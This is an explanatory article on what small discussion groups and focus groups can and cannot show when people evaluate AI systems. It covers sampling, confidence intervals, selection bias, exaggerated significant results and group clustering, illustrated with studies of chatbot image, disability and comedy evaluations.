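# What small discussion groups can and cannot show in AI evaluation

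## How small discussion groups are used to evaluate AI systems

In small-group evaluation, a few dozen people judge an AI system's outputs and then explain their judgements to one another. Participants usually begin by scoring each output on a scale by themselves. They then join a discussion group, such as a focus group or workshop, where a moderator leads a conversation, usually among 3 to 12 people, so that researchers can collect judgements and the reasons for them. Researchers use this method to assess qualities that have no answer key, such as whether a picture insults the people it shows.

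The results can be hard to interpret. Suppose twenty people rate how appropriate a chatbot's answers are from 1 to 7. Fifteen of them average 5, and the other five, all from one religious minority, average 3. Perhaps the chatbot handles that minority's customs badly and most members would say so. But the recruiter may have happened to choose five harsh raters, or the five may have interpreted "appropriate" more strictly than the others did. The averages are consistent with all three explanations. If the five explain that the chatbot keeps suggesting meals their religion forbids, the developer has a specific fault to look for and can confirm it with a few more prompts, but still doesn't know how many members of the minority would mind.

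The twenty people are the sample, the people a study observes. The population is the larger group the researchers want to draw conclusions about, such as all adult members of that minority in one country. To estimate how common a view is in a population, researchers need a sample that resembles it and is large enough to keep chance error small, ideally one drawn at random. If they want to understand the view, they need people who know the matter first-hand and have time to talk.

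In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) asked people from eight countries to judge pictures of their own country that Google's Gemini had produced from prompts such as a request for a birthday party in Uganda. The Ugandan raters called 60% of their pictures demeaning, the Nigerians 3% and the Swiss none. These are shares of pictures, not of people, and each country had only about three raters, one of them a member of the research team. The conversations were more informative. The Ugandans objected that the pictures showed villages and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss had marked every one of their pictures as a stereotype but took no offence, because Switzerland itself promotes the same idealised image, partly to attract tourists. A small group can show that a thatched hut is a poor picture of Kampala, since one well-informed Ugandan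 is enough for that, but it cannot show what share of the country would find the picture demeaning.

### What the evaluations are for

Small discussion groups are most often used to evaluate the cultural fit and offensiveness of AI systems. They are also used to assess how useful a system is to a profession. In 2023, for example, twenty professional comedians tried out chatbots as writing tools. Other groups discuss what norms a chatbot should follow, as when researchers in the STELA project consulted community groups in the United States. In all of these cases, the standard depends on the judgement of the people affected, which a developer cannot look up.

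An automated benchmark, a fixed set of test items that software scores, works well only when somebody has already written down what a good answer is. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) put 175 prompts about disability to three models from 2024 and 2025, and people with lived experience of disability labelled the 525 responses as harmful or safe. Two automated filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech classifier, flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the annotators had called harmful, all of them in the category of stereotyping. They missed harms such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done.

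That comparison is a little unfair because both filters look for abuse. A current language model instructed to look for dangerous or pitying advice might catch far more. But someone has to write those instructions, and the list of harms in *DisaBench* came partly from five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests a less labour-intensive approach, in which a language model drafts the criteria and community members correct them.

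Human raters without the relevant experience can miss subtle harms. When two annotators in *DisaBench* disagreed, a fifth person decided. This adjudicator had expertise in red teaming (deliberately provoking a system into failure) but no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. The finding is suggestive at best because it comes from one person who saw only the disputed cases.

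Another weakness of quick ratings from a paid online crowd is that when they show no clear preference, researchers may not be able to tell why. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested techniques meant to make models better at inferring what a person believes or wants. The techniques raised scores on multiple-choice story tests but brought no consistent gain when the models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024) helped simulated users with mathematics, coding or editing. The team also had 100 crowd workers hold short conversations about personal troubles and rank the replies of the different versions. Agreement among the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 for one family of models and 0.004 for the other. Gong and colleagues suspect both that the versions were nearly indistinguishable and that participants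 wanted different things from the conversation, but the rankings alone cannot separate these explanations.

Even a careful rating can miss what the rater thinks. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, Irish participants reported fairly positive feelings about pictures of Irish families. But in conversation they complained that the families were always shown drinking, and described small insults that added up. Their emotion scores may have been positive because they had laughed at the pictures.

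### A session from recruitment to coding

Researchers usually choose participants for their relevant experience instead of at random, which is called purposive sampling. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-made stories in five African communities, selected people who identified with the community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. Researchers often combine this with convenience sampling, which takes whoever is easy to reach. Kiden and colleagues, for example, wanted people from particular cultures and found them by convenience. Researchers also do not control who accepts an invitation. *Street Review* (2025), a Montréal project on how welcoming streets look to different residents, invited 28 people it had already interviewed, and 12 came.

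The organisers then choose the material. A generative model gives a different output each time, so results based on one picture per prompt would depend a good deal on chance. Kiden and colleagues used 13 prompts for each of the eight countries and generated three pictures per prompt, 312 in all. In their procedure, raters also write down what they expect a fair picture to contain before they see any, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the output.

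Participants next score individually, so that the researchers have a record of what each person thought before hearing the others. They usually give Likert ratings, which are judgements on a short ordered scale, such as 1 (not appropriate) to 7 (fully appropriate). The numbers are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators rated the answers of six language models to Arabic prompts from 1 ("strongly culturally inappropriate") to 5 ("fully culturally appropriate"). A 3 meant "neutral or context-dependent", which combines two different opinions. The annotators also had to justify every rating in writing, in 46 words on average, so a reader of the data can often tell which opinion a 3 represented.

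In the discussion, a moderator asks for the reasons behind the scores and tends to dwell on the items where people disagreed. Reiter's *Qualitative evaluation* describes a typical set of sessions that a doctoral student ran in 2024 to find out whether GPT-4 could explain medical records to patients. The three groups of about eight people included patients and caregivers, clinicians, computer scientists and health-service IT staff. Participants read the model's summaries individually and then talked for about an hour. In a separate exercise, people had rated and annotated such summaries and found wrong web links, misreported lab results and American usages. The discussion groups raised broader concerns. Almost all the patients said they would struggle to trust the system, and they found the summaries not tailored enough to the individual. The researchers had not paid enough attention to trust,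 so they had not asked about it in the structured exercise.

Moderators can also assign participants to opposing sides. In *StartFlow* (2026), an evaluation of a software-design method, three of the seven participants had to argue for the method and four against it. This produces arguments quickly, but it is poor evidence of what the participants believed, since people told to criticize a method will find something to criticize whatever they think of it.

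Some sessions end with a second rating, made after discussion. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a later account of the Montréal project, describes 12 people in three groups who scored 20 street photographs alone, discussed them, and then scored them again as a group. The photographs were not AI outputs, but the procedure would be the same for AI-generated images. According to *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), from the same project, the discussion led some participants to notice other details or to read the criteria differently, and the group scores were not simply averages of the individual ones. A team that collects both kinds of score should keep both, because a negotiated group score measures something different from individual scores.

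After the discussions, researchers turn the conversations into data. *Tapping into Privacy* (2023) ran three two-hour groups with 15 people, used the video-call software to transcribe them, and checked the transcripts against the recordings. The next step is coding, in which an analyst attaches short labels to passages so that different wordings of the same point end up together. When Reiter asked colleagues what makes an evaluation hard to reproduce, one wrote "Small Sample Size" and another wrote that the "Number of subjects is important", and both answers got the same label. Analysts then group the labels into recurring patterns, a procedure known as thematic analysis. In the eight-country picture study, each researcher instead summarised their own group's conversation and picked out the points that seemed most salient, which is quicker but relies more on one person's judgement.

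### Who takes part, and how many

Groups have to be small because people take turns speaking. *StartFlow* gives a range of 3 to 12 participants, with 4 to 8 as typical. *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which put 30 people into five groups, warns that conversations with more than ten can become hard to manage. Even smaller groups may work better, since *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) cites a finding that two groups of four yielded more information than one group of eight.

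The best-known count of participants per study is *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016), which reviewed every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, a leading conference in human-computer interaction. The most common number of participants was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. In-person interview studies averaged 16 people and focus-group studies averaged 21, though the focus-group figure is based on only five studies. Small samples still seem to be common in user studies involving language models. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found a median of 12 participants in the user studies it reviewed.

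These numbers describe common practice and don't establish that a sample is large enough. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), an interview study about the personal details a language model can infer from someone's chats, defends its sample size partly by citing twelve as the usual number. Caine had cautioned against relying on such a norm by itself, since many studies may be small because of limited money and time. Caine also objects to reviewers dismissing a study as "too small" without saying what it is too small for. Twelve people can be enough to learn what nurses dislike about a tool, but far too few to estimate how many nurses dislike it.

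The participants also tend not to represent the world's population. Linxen (2021) found that 73% of the findings in CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 were based on Western samples, from countries with less than 12% of the world's population. In much of the recent work on cultural fit, researchers deliberately recruit participants from outside Western countries.

### Breadth and depth on one budget

Discussion studies have few participants mainly because they take a lot of staff time. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) reviewed 101 papers on online privacy, in which the median survey had 393 participants and the median interview study had 20. Interviews and discussion groups need a researcher present, unlike questionnaires, and the transcripts then take many more hours of work.

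A team with 160 staff hours, about a month of one person's work, can collect 500 short questionnaires or hold eight recorded two-hour discussions, each with six participants and two staff members in the room. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Staff hours (illustrative) | 500 questionnaires | Eight discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and piloting | 40 | 16 |
| Recruiting and scheduling | 20 | 24 |
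| Running the sessions | 0 | 32 |
| Checking answers or transcripts | 50 | 32 |
| Analysis or coding | 50 | 56 |
| **Total** | **160** | **160** |
| People heard | 500 | 48 |
| Time asked of each person | 5 minutes | 2 hours |

The questionnaires reach ten times as many people. If the team drew those people at random from a defined population and most of them answered, it could estimate how common an objection is in that population. The discussions give the team 16 hours of talk, in which a moderator can ask what somebody meant. But a two-hour discussion among six people leaves each person an average of at most 20 minutes to speak, which limits how much detail they can give. Paying participants widens the cost gap, since the discussions take 96 hours of their time and the questionnaires about 42.

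Whether discussion groups or questionnaires are the better use of a team's budget depends on what the team already knows. A questionnaire measures only the objections its author thought to list. If the medical team in 2024 had spent its whole budget on 500 rating forms about accuracy and wording, it would have had a good estimate of how often people noticed a wrong lab result, but it might never have learned that the patients did not trust the system. A comment box lets people raise some unlisted objections at little cost, but nobody can ask them follow-up questions.

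## What a few dozen ratings can say about a population

If twenty comedians give chatbots a middling score, comedians in general may still rate them differently, for two reasons. Random sampling error comes from chance in who is picked, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Selection bias arises when the recruiting method favours some people over others, and recruiting more people in the same way does not reduce it.

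Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, held four workshops in 2023, one with 10 comedians at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and three online with 3, 4 and 3 participants. All 20 were professionals who performed live and already used AI in their work. Each spent about 45 minutes writing material alone with a language model, then filled in questionnaires before joining an hour of group discussion.

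One questionnaire measured the Creativity Support Index, a score out of 100 for how well a tool supports creative work. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 10, two for each of six qualities such as enjoyment and exploration. They also say which quality matters more to them in each of 15 pairs, which determines each quality's weight in the score. One of the six is collaboration with other people, which hardly applies to someone writing alone with a chatbot. The comedians averaged 54.6, on a scale where Mirowski and colleagues treat 90 as excellent and 50 as mediocre.

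### Chance error in an average

Another twenty comedians would have produced a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation. It depends on how much individuals differ, which the standard deviation (SD) describes, and on how many of them there are:

standard error = SD ÷ √(number of people)

The comedians' SD was 18.1, so the standard error is 18.1 ÷ √20, or about 4.0 points.

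A 95% confidence interval is a range of population values compatible with the data, calculated by a method that covers the true value in 95% of random samples. For an average, it extends about two standard errors to either side. With twenty people the multiplier is 2.09, compared with 1.96 for large samples, because the SD is itself estimated from only twenty scores. This gives a margin of about 8.5 points and an interval from 46 to 63. If the twenty had been a random sample, the population average could plausibly be a little below "mediocre" or well above it, but even a sample this small would rule out an average near "excellent".

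The interval describes the average rating and doesn't measure how much comedians agree. One participant thought AI was "very bad at this", while another got details from it that could be worked into a piece. A sample of two thousand would narrow the interval to less than a point on either side without reducing that disagreement.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Twenty people drawn from a thousand comedians give almost the same standard error as twenty drawn from a hundred thousand.

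Counts from small groups are less precise than many readers expect. Six of the twenty comedians described the chatbots' output as "bland" or "generic". If the comedians had been a random sample answering a yes-or-no question, the 95% interval for the population would run from about 15% to 52%. But the remark came up in conversation, so the other fourteen may have agreed without saying so. Mirowski and colleagues report that four groups were enough for saturation, the point at which further groups add no new themes. Saturation concerns the range of opinions, and reaching it doesn't make a percentage more precise.

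### Selection bias

The twenty comedians were not a random sample. Mirowski and colleagues approached people who were performing at the Fringe or whom they already knew, and they wanted comedians who used AI. They write that this probably biased the results and may have made the scores more favourable than comedians at large would have given.

The researchers had a decent reason to recruit comedians who already advertised their use of AI or discussed it in their material. Using AI can damage a comedian's reputation, and one participant had lost friends over an AI show. Inviting people who were already open about it reduced that risk. A random sample would have included many comedians with more to lose from taking part, and many would probably have refused.

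A larger sample alone would not have helped, as this example shows. Suppose all professional comedians would average 46, and those who already use AI would average 54. Both averages are invented, but the standard deviation of 18.1 comes from the real study. A researcher samples only AI users, at random, and uses their average to estimate the average for all comedians.

| AI-using comedians sampled | Standard error | Margin of the 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 46 |
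|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | ±8.5 | about 53% |
| 80 | 2.0 | ±4.0 | about 3% |
| 320 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | almost none |

The smallest study's interval contains the true value about half the time, and only because the interval is so wide. The largest study would look the most convincing, but its interval is almost certain to miss the true value.

Researchers can sometimes correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this doesn't work for a group with nobody in the sample. If one comedian in ten used AI (again an invented figure), a sample of AI users would leave out the other nine-tenths. The average rating among those comedians could be anything from 0 to 100, so the average for all comedians could be anywhere between about 5 and 95. To narrow that range, researchers have to make assumptions about the comedians who don't use AI, or ask them.

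Knowing the likely direction of a bias still helps. If comedians who already use AI are an unusually friendly audience, and they still gave the chatbots 54.6, the profession as a whole would probably have rated the tools of 2023 no higher. Politeness towards the hosts could also have raised the scores a little, and a larger sample would not remove that effect. The organisers worked at Google DeepMind, which develops such models, and two of them performed with AI themselves. Some participants asked the organisers which side they were on. This reasoning could be wrong, because experienced users may also be harder to impress, but it supports a conclusion better than the interval from 46 to 63 does.

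### August and December 2023

Mirowski and colleagues also compared the scores from August 2023 (mean 50, SD 15.8) with those from December (mean 60, SD 19.6), and "did not observe a significant change". The workshop sizes imply ten people on each side. For a difference between two separate groups, the standard error combines the uncertainty of both:

standard error of the difference = √(15.8² ÷ 10 + 19.6² ÷ 10) ≈ 8.0

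The observed rise was 10 points. The multiplier for groups this small is 2.11, which makes the margin about 17 points, so the 95% interval runs from −7 to +27. The interval includes zero, which is what "no significant change" means here, but it also includes a rise of 27 points, which would take a tool most of the way from mediocre to excellent. The data fit a rise of 20 points exactly as well as they fit no rise, so they don't show that the newer models were no better.

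Researchers can use the minimum detectable effect to judge in advance whether a comparison is worth making. It is the smallest true difference that would give a study of a given size a stated chance, usually 80%, of producing a confidence interval that excludes zero. In large samples it equals 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of estimates to reach that threshold. For two groups of ten the factor is closer to 3, which gives about 24 points. A true improvement of 10 points would have produced a significant result less than a quarter of the time.

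In *Composable Prompting Workspaces for Creative Writing* (2025), 18 people rated an ordinary chat interface and a new writing tool on the same index, leaving out collaboration. The chat interface averaged 61.7 and the new tool 82.1. The standard deviation for the chat interface was 18.5, so the comedians' spread was not unusual. The comedians study would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a gap as large as the 20 points between these averages.

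That study could detect it because the same 18 people judged both tools. Someone who rates one tool generously tends to rate the other generously too, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this out. If the same ten comedians had come back in December and their two sets of scores had correlated at 0.5, the standard error would have fallen from 8.0 to 5.7 and the minimum detectable effect from 24 points to about 18. With different people each time, Mirowski and colleagues would have needed about 50 comedians per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise.

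Showing that nothing changed is harder still. The researcher has to decide the largest change, in either direction, that would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. If comedians wouldn't care about a change of 5 points either way, the study would need more than 200 people in each round to have a good chance of showing that the change was within 5 points, even if the true change were zero.

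Even a more precise comparison would not have isolated the effect of newer models. In August the comedians met in Edinburgh and used ChatGPT-3.5 through a plain text interface that the researchers supplied. The later participants were different people who joined online and used their own accounts with their choice of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Google's Bard. People generally like a tool better when they have chosen it, which could explain the ten extra points. Anyone who picked ChatGPT-3.5 also wasn't using a newer model. The calculation also treats people in the same workshop as independent, which may make the interval too narrow.

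In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot's tone affects how well people find their way across a map. They randomly assigned participants to a friendly or a direct version of the same chatbot, and both versions gave the same route. With random assignment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, which the standard error accounts for. Random assignment does not make the participants representative of a population, which would require random sampling as well.

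### Smaller groups within the twenty

Mirowski and colleagues also broke the index down by the comedians' backgrounds. People with professional exposure to AI gave the tools higher scores, as did those who had performed AI-written material rather than only experimented with it. Improvisers, dancers, and actors and directors from theatre and film scored the tools higher than full-time stand-up comedians did. Scores were also higher among people who had used the chatbot in a language other than English, or in several languages.

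These patterns are plausible, but they are also about what chance would produce. In the text, Mirowski and colleagues give only the direction of each difference, without group sizes or tests. If a breakdown put 5 comedians in one group and 15 in the other, the minimum detectable effect would be about 28 points. Splitting the twenty comedians at random into two groups of ten would produce an average gap of 6 or 7 points. With four such splits, the largest gap would average about 12 points.

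The four breakdowns are also unlikely to be four separate pieces of evidence. The same twenty people appear in each, and an improviser who has worked professionally with AI and performed its material would count towards three of the patterns. Two of the researchers run a theatre company that improvises with AI, and they recruited partly through their own network, so such people may well have taken part. A few enthusiasts could account for most of the patterns.

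The finding about language deserves a follow-up because it conflicts with what some participants said. One complained that the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi after the whole conversation had switched to Indian languages. Perhaps people writing in other languages expected less, or valued the chatbot as a translator, a use that several participants mentioned. The scores can't show whether either explanation is right. They also can't show whether women or ethnic minorities rated the tools differently, because the researchers collected no demographic data, to protect participants' anonymity. Mirowski and colleagues say such an analysis would need a different study design and different recruitment.

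Researchers can reasonably report patterns like these as ideas to test. Derner and colleagues, for example, found no significant evidence that the chatbot's tone affected men and women differently, and they labelled the patterns they saw within each gender as exploratory.

### Why significant results from small samples are exaggerated

A statistically significant result from a small study can greatly exaggerate the true effect, because only large estimates reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains why some researchers are wrong to assume that an effect must be large if a small study detected it. The comparison between August and December has a standard error of 8, so a difference must be at least 16 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5, every significant estimate is more than three times that size. A few will have the wrong sign, because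 chance occasionally produces a large difference in the opposite direction.

They propose calculating how often this would happen if somebody repeated the study many times. The calculation needs the standard error and an assumed true difference, which should come from outside the study. It gives the probability of a significant result (the power), the share of significant results with the wrong sign (the Type S error rate), and the average factor by which significant results exaggerate the true difference (the exaggeration ratio, or Type M error). The table gives all three for a standard error of 8, using the large-sample approximation.

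| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of a significant result | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 24% | 19 points | 9.4 times |
| 5 points | 10% | 5% | 19 points | 3.9 times |
| 10 points | 24% | 0.3% | 20 points | 2.0 times |

The average significant result is about the same in every row, so a significant difference of 19 points from a study this size mostly reflects the study's standard error and tells a reader little about the true difference. This problem nearly disappears when power reaches 80%. Gelman and Carlin calculate that significant results then exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 1.12 on average and have about a one in a million chance of showing the wrong sign.

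One of Gelman and Carlin's examples closely resembles the first row. Psychologists had reported that women at different points of the menstrual cycle differed by 17 percentage points in their voting preferences before the 2012 US presidential election, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had shown total support for Obama moving by only 7 points during the campaign, so Gelman and Carlin thought a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible. On that assumption, the study had a 6% chance of a significant result. A significant result would have a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction and would on average be 9.7 times too large.

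This filter did not affect the comedians' 10-point rise, because Mirowski and colleagues reported it even though it was not significant. The estimate is imprecise, but nobody selected it for being large. It could still mislead later if readers remember only the most striking of the breakdowns, or if another team plans a study around the 10 points. Fifty people per round would be enough to detect a true difference of 10 points, but detecting a true difference of 5 would take about 200 per round.

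*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a 2026 article by Daniël Lakens and colleagues, argues that these calculations help little in designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends that researchers test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size worth caring about, and report the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. For the two rounds of comedians that is about 17 points, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the true difference. That guess is the weak spot in Gelman and Carlin's method, because a sceptic who assumes a tiny effect can make almost any small study look hopeless. In a blog post, *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Lakens quotes Gelman as saying that the calculations mainly have "rhetorical value". Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates estimates. For a study of twenty people,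 the critical effect size is probably the more useful figure to report, and a table like the one above is better for explaining why it matters.

### Later work with comedians and writers

The comedians study used models from 2023, so its score of 54.6 is out of date. Even at the time, the answer depended on whom researchers asked and what they asked about. In a 2024 study, participants rated jokes without knowing who had written them, and nearly 70% found ChatGPT's funnier than those of ordinary people, according to USC Today. The same researchers had people rate satirical headlines, and Chortle's *chatgpt writes funnier jokes than humans* (2024) gives the averages as 2.37 for ChatGPT and 2.49 for the professional writers of *The Onion*. These results don't contradict the comedians, because an audience can laugh at a finished joke from a tool that a professional finds tiresome to write with.

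In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) held similar sessions with 25 writers and performers, including comedians, who tried a story-writing tool built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The participants' ratings were again mixed. Many praised how the tool structured scenes, but one found it "not great at dialogue", and attempts to make it write like Brecht or Pinter failed. The tool has since moved to newer Gemini models, so these judgements are also becoming out of date.

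*Fabula* still recruited through personal networks, with early participants leading the researchers to others. Its 25 participants give a standard error only about a tenth smaller than 20 do. The researchers again broke down the Creativity Support Index by profession. This time theatre makers gave the lowest scores, whereas in 2023 theatre people had been among those who scored the chatbots higher than stand-up comedians did. The tools and comparison groups differed, so neither result refutes the other, but the later one would have surprised a developer who had taken the earlier pattern as a general fact about theatre people.

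The project also collected ratings from many more people, including colleagues at Google DeepMind and outside volunteers who signed up to use the tool. The colleagues tended to like the pictures the tool generated for each scene. The professional writers were divided, and some saw little use for pictures in writing a play. The developers made the pictures optional.

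## Why people in one discussion are not independent data points

The standard errors for the comedians were calculated as if each person's score were a separate piece of evidence. Members of one discussion group are usually too similar for that. Recruiters often find a whole group in one place, such as a charity or a workplace, so its members may share opinions before anyone speaks. They also influence one another while they talk.

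A study of an Austrian algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work shows the effect of recruitment. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 31 people in eight groups, and 12 others in individual interviews, whether the public employment agency should use the algorithm. Outside organisations helped assemble seven of the eight groups. Everyone read a short newspaper-style article and voted privately before discussing the algorithm. Ten of the 31 were in favour, including four of the five people in one group and three of the four in another. Four groups had no supporters.

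Researchers can isolate the effect of discussion by assigning people to groups at random. In *Links Between Behavior Change Techniques and Mechanisms of Action*, Connell, Carey and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 105 specialists into five groups of 21. The specialists rated whether techniques such as social support change behaviour through particular mechanisms, such as attitudes. They discussed the ratings anonymously online for two weeks, then rated the links again.

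The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the members of a group are, as the share of the total variation in ratings that lies between groups rather than within them. Over the 52 questions that all five groups rated, the ICC averaged about 0.02 before discussion and 0.06 afterwards. On one question that every group had discussed, it rose from 0.01 to 0.24. The researchers also changed the rating scale between rounds, so discussion may not explain the whole increase. The ICC for the first votes in the Austrian study is much higher, about 0.39, but with eight groups the 95% interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.8.

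### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance increases the variance of an average. (The variance is the standard deviation squared.) Suppose each rating has variance σ², and take a group of m people. If their ratings were independent, the variance of the group's total would be mσ². But any two members have something in common, which adds ICC × σ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

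variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

variance of the average = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If the ratings were independent, the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ m, so the part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies that variance. It stays the same when we average over several groups of the same size. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by the design effect, which is how many independent people would give an equally precise average.

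The STELA project consulted 44 people in eight groups, an average of 5.5 per group. The table shows how many independent people they would be equivalent to at different intraclass correlations (ICCs).

| ICC | Design effect | Effective number of people | Standard error compared with independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 44 | the same |
| 0.05 | 1.23 | 36 | 11% larger |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 30 | 20% larger |
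| 0.3 | 2.35 | 19 | 53% larger |
| 1 | 5.50 | 8 | 135% larger |

In the last row, everybody in a group gives the same rating, so the researchers have learned eight opinions.

The right ICC is hard to know in advance. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?* cites a figure of 0.06 for therapy groups. The ICC could easily be higher for groups recruited from a single organisation. For the same number of people, larger groups also leave fewer effective participants. The 105 specialists sat in groups of 21, so even an ICC of 0.06 gives a design effect of 2.2 and leaves about 48 effective participants. With an ICC of 0.1, splitting STELA's 44 people into four groups of 11 would reduce the effective number from 30 to 22.

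### Comparing two communities

Clustering is a bigger problem when researchers compare communities. Suppose they hold two discussions in each of two communities, and on a scale from 1 to 7 the groups average 5.2 and 4.6 in the first community and 3.8 and 3.0 in the second. The community averages differ by 1.5 points. To judge whether chance could produce that gap, the researchers need to know how much groups from the same community vary. They have only two observations of this, a difference of 0.6 in one community and 0.8 in the other.

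The comparison has two degrees of freedom, meaning two independent pieces of information for estimating chance variation. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, give the usual rule as 2K − 2, where K is the number of groups on each side. The standard error of the gap is 0.5. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.7 and includes zero. If the researchers ignored the groups and counted 22 participants, they would have 20 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.09. Even with the same standard error, the interval would then run from 0.5 to 2.5, and they would report a significant difference.

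Hemming and Taljaard put the bare minimum at four groups per side. With two per side, there are only six ways to assign the four groups to the two communities, so a third of the time chance alone would put both groups from one community below both from the other, in one direction or the other. With four per side there are 70 ways, and chance would separate the communities completely only about 3% of the time. Four per side is still few; *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* cites a rule of thumb of at least 8 to 10 groups per condition for adequate power.

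A study with only one discussion group per community has no degrees of freedom for testing whether the communities differ. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticised a Thai trial for a similar flaw in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*. The trial gave a treatment for depression at one hospital and usual care at another, with 41 patients in each. Any difference in outcomes could have come from the hospitals, and recruiting more patients at the same two hospitals would not have solved that.

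The Austrian votes show that a single group can be misleading. Schmude and colleagues held two groups of current or former job-seekers, the people whom the algorithm would score. In the first vote, nobody in one group supported the algorithm, but four of the five people in the other did. A team that held only one of these discussions could have reported that job-seekers rejected the algorithm or that they welcomed it, depending on which group it chose.

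### How people influence one another

In a classic conformity experiment in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern, each seated with five actors. When the actors were wrong, the students gave a wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned a franc for each correct answer. Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions and randomly varied the actors' answers. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

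Asch's basic result with lines has replicated well. Franzen and Mader cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%, and later studies in Japan and in Bosnia and Herzegovina found rates of 25% and 35%. The effect of paying people is less settled, since some earlier experiments found that money increased conformity. *Manufacturing Pessimism* also points out that most answers in Asch's critical trials, about 68%, were independent.

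In a discussion group, unlike in these experiments, people give reasons and rarely all oppose one person. The students also answered in front of the others, so nobody knows how many had changed their minds. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports an experiment closer to a normal conversation. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes about a local political issue, 38% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. The study had only 58 participants, so these percentages are imprecise.

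Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. *The Influence of Group Psychology on Network Cluster Behavior* traces the idea to James Stoner's 1961 research on group decisions. In a study of 132 Chinese undergraduates, *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI* found a modest increase in polarisation among students who discussed AI in groups (regression coefficient 0.28, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.52). The increase was larger among students who researched the subject alone. None of the eight groups in Austria moved further in the direction of its first vote, though four could not because they were already unanimous. I would not assume polarisation in any given study without checking the individual ratings.

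A dominant speaker can make a whole group's ratings reflect one person's view. This is a particular worry when the others defer to status, which is a poor guide to accuracy. In the workshops that *Expert Status and Performance* describes, discussion improved the experts' average accuracy every time, but the most highly regarded person often did worse than the group's average afterwards. One person doesn't always dominate, though. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 125 groups of four discussed estimation questions in text chats, and the most and least confident members each sent about a quarter of the messages. Spoken discussions may be less equal, because people can talk over one another.

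There is less evidence about moderators. FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* describes an experiment in which African American men in North Carolina discussed health, 310 of them in 40 groups and 40 in individual interviews. The same white woman ran every session. Mental illness came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews. FHI 360 suggests that her presence may have affected a lone interviewee differently from a group of men, but testing that would require other moderators. The groups also included nearly eight times as many men, so there were fewer mentions per man in the groups.

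*Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* notes that patients treated by the same professional may have similar outcomes because of that person's skill or enthusiasm. A moderator could affect ratings in a similar way. If one moderator runs all the groups in one community and another runs all the groups in the other, nobody can separate the moderators' effect from a difference between the communities. Where language and trust allow, each moderator should therefore work in both communities.

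### The same task alone and in groups

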